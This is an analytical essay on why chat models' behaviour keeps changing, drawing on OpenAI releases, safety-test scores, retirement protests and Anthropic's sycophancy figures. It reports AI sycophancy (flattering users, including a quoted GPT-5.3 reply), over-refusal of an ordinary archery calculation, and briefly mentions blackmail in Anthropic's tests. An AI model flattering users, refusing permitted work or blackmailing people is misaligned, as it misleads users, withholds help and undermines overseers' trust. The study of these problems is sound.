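GPT-5.3 shows how hard it can be to fix a tone that only some people dislike. OpenAI thought GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about how users felt, so it cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." in GPT-5.3. Some of the 73 people who would want sympathy for the panicking student might welcome those words, but the 27 who prefer bluntness would probably hate them.

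In one of OpenAI's comparisons, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2's answer opens by assuring the user that they aren't broken, which OpenAI calls unhelpful. GPT-5.3's answer leaves this out, but later suggests that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and describes the user as wanting authenticity and depth. This is arguably still flattery, even though OpenAI chose the answer to show its progress. Removing a phrase that users complain about is easier than removing the tendency to flatter, especially if many users enjoy being flattered.

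Refusals raise a similar problem. In response to a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 began with a long explanation of what it wouldn't do, while GPT-5.3's reply requested the arrow's speed and began the calculation. Most archers would prefer the second reply, but someone worried about weapons might prefer the first, and that person isn't in the conversation to rate either one.

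OpenAI has changed the default style eight times since around the time of GPT-5.1, when users became able to adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Those settings should have resolved much of the disagreement about tone, but they may be too crude to give people what they want, or most people may never open them.

### Faults that come back with a new model

Developers repeat some corrections even though the behavior they want hasn't changed. In 2026, OpenAI ran the same difficult safety tests on successive versions of its everyday chat model and measured the percentage of replies that complied with its policies.

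| Test | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Emotional reliance, in long conversations | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm, in long conversations | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

On sexual content and gore, compliance fell with GPT-5.5, recovered with its updates and fell again with GPT-5.6. OpenAI found all of these drops statistically significant. It did not report significance for the small dips on emotional reliance. The August drop on self-harm was significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and is still investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy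 in May.

Production versions of these models have extra safeguards, and OpenAI built the tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users see such replies. But they illustrate why the number of updates is a poor measure of how fast preferences change. Each new model has to learn the company's policies again and may learn some of them less well than the last one did, so OpenAI could need two rounds of repairs even if nobody's views on gore changed between March and August.

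Leike's optimism about simple fixes also needs qualifying, because the faults with sexual content and gore partly came back in OpenAI's next model, unlike the blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

A developer that tests this way will never get a final score. OpenAI introduced these tests because its models were scoring close to full marks on the older ones, and it will presumably replace these too. Results from different reports also aren't comparable. On the test for hateful content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% in the May report and 100% in the August one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change over time, so a reader who compared the two reports could mistake a change in testing for an improvement in the model.

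### Why users protest when models retire

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so its share among them was presumably higher.

OpenAI argued that the retirement was now reasonable because newer models had gained the warmth and creativity people had asked for. But according to Fortune, the protesters found GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. This is the clearest sign in the record of a contested target. These users wanted a companion, while the Model Spec has since October 2025 discouraged behaviour that makes people emotionally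 reliant on the assistant. Neither better training nor a warmth setting can give these users what they want while following the Spec.

Other protests are harder to explain by a lasting difference in taste. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users ask the company to keep GPT-5.1 because GPT-5.2 feels flatter and less emotionally responsive. When GPT-5.2 itself disappeared from ChatGPT's menu in June 2026, a user complained in *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* about the sudden loss of continuity in long conversations. By November people were mourning GPT-5.6, which had been in ChatGPT for less than five months.

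Different people may have complained each time, each attached to a different style. But people also get used to a model, learn how to phrase requests for it and build up long conversations with it. One contributor to the GPT-5.1 thread had spent over a year developing a personal and creative context, and used it to deal with trauma. Someone like that loses something with any replacement, even one that a newcomer would prefer. If familiarity is the main cause of the complaints, protests will follow every retirement however well OpenAI matches people's preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether it has done so.

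The latest protest fits either explanation. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) describes a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI tuned for everyday chat, with better image understanding, web research and instruction following. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6. People were already protesting its loss a month earlier, while the replacement was still rolling out, so they had probably had little time to compare the two models.

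### Sycophancy at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures suggest that sycophancy is a problem beyond OpenAI, so OpenAI's own choices, such as rewarding thumbs-up ratings, may not fully explain it. In 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, with rates of 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships.

These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's fall from 14.5% to under 6%, because OpenAI used prompts designed to provoke flattery and the two companies may also define flattery differently. Comparing Anthropic's topics with each other is more informative. If a model wrongly praises someone's code, an error message will soon reveal the problem, but nothing comparable happens when it wrongly agrees that a partner is to blame for every argument. The model has only one side of the story, and the person telling it will often be pleased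 by agreement.

In conversations about spirituality, the correct response may be unclear. If a believer describes a sign from God and the model takes the belief seriously, one judge might call the reply respectful and another might call it sycophantic. Some of the 38% may therefore reflect disagreement about what the model should do, and developers could lower that portion through training only by choosing one judge's standard over the other's.

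An average like 9% also depends on what people ask about. Suppose a model flatters users in 25% of conversations about relationships and 7% of all others. If relationships make up a tenth of the conversations, the overall rate is 8.8%. If they grow to a fifth, it rises to 10.6%, even though the model hasn't changed.

### New uses, lawsuits and competition

Changes in how people used ChatGPT affected OpenAI. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, the company wrote that people had started asking for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does much more harm in a conversation about stopping medication than in a birthday poem, so the damage from it could have grown even if people's views on flattery stayed the same.

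Agents have created new questions in the same way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT gained the ability in August 2026 to complete tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, and it asks for confirmation before consequential steps such as a payment. A chatbot that only wrote text didn't need a rule about when to ask for confirmation. Much of what OpenAI added to the Model Spec in September 2025 addresses questions like this. People are answering these questions for the first time, so this isn't preference drift, but it still requires upkeep, which will last as long as companies keep finding new uses for their models.

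New uses don't explain the rules for teenagers as well, because teenagers had been using ChatGPT for years. Legal pressure may be part of the reason. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Over the next four months, OpenAI issued guidance on distress, delusions and users under 18. It attributes the October changes to the advice of mental health experts and the December ones to teenagers' developmental needs. The timing doesn't show whether the lawsuit or these reasons mattered more, and the lawsuit could also have drawn attention to something that most people already wanted.

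Competition affects when companies update their models. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2 as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini, aimed at professional work. OpenAI then adjusted the model's tone in January and again in February, which would be consistent with a hurried release. Companies would keep releasing new models to compete even if everybody agreed about how models should behave. Competition could also push them towards whatever users like immediately, the signal that misled OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to retire models, since it says that dropping old ones lets it concentrate on those most people use.

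### Complaints and changes that don't match

Some users may complain about changes that never happened, either because they have become pickier or because an announcement has prompted them to look for differences. But outsiders can't easily dismiss a complaint by checking the release notes, because the notes are incomplete. They have no entry for the launch of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 Instant, or for the June and August 2026 updates, which OpenAI announced elsewhere.

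Sometimes OpenAI changed the model unintentionally. In January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its two lighter settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened thinking time on the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later, so any complaints in the meantime that GPT-5.2 was thinking less would have been correct.

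The notes can also describe a change too narrowly. OpenAI described the 28 May update as improving style and quality, but compliance on its hard tests of sexual content also rose from 83.6% to 98.9% between the two versions. A user who found the updated model more restrictive would have found no explanation in the notes. In August 2024, OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty of describing such changes, telling users that they tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o but that it couldn't yet say exactly how the answers differed.

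Staggered releases can be used to measure changes that users only imagine. Paying users received the June 2026 update a day before free users did. If free users had complained just as much on that first day, they would have been complaining about a model they didn't yet have. OpenAI could run a longer test by giving the update to a random half of its users and asking everyone whether the model had changed.

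OpenAI could also keep its old models for research after retiring them from ChatGPT. The same people could compare replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 without knowing which model wrote each one, then repeat the comparison a year later. If most of them chose the newest model when the names were hidden, familiarity would explain much of the protest. If they split into the same camps both times, that would show a lasting disagreement about what people want from a model. If they changed their choices together, that would show that their preferences change over time.
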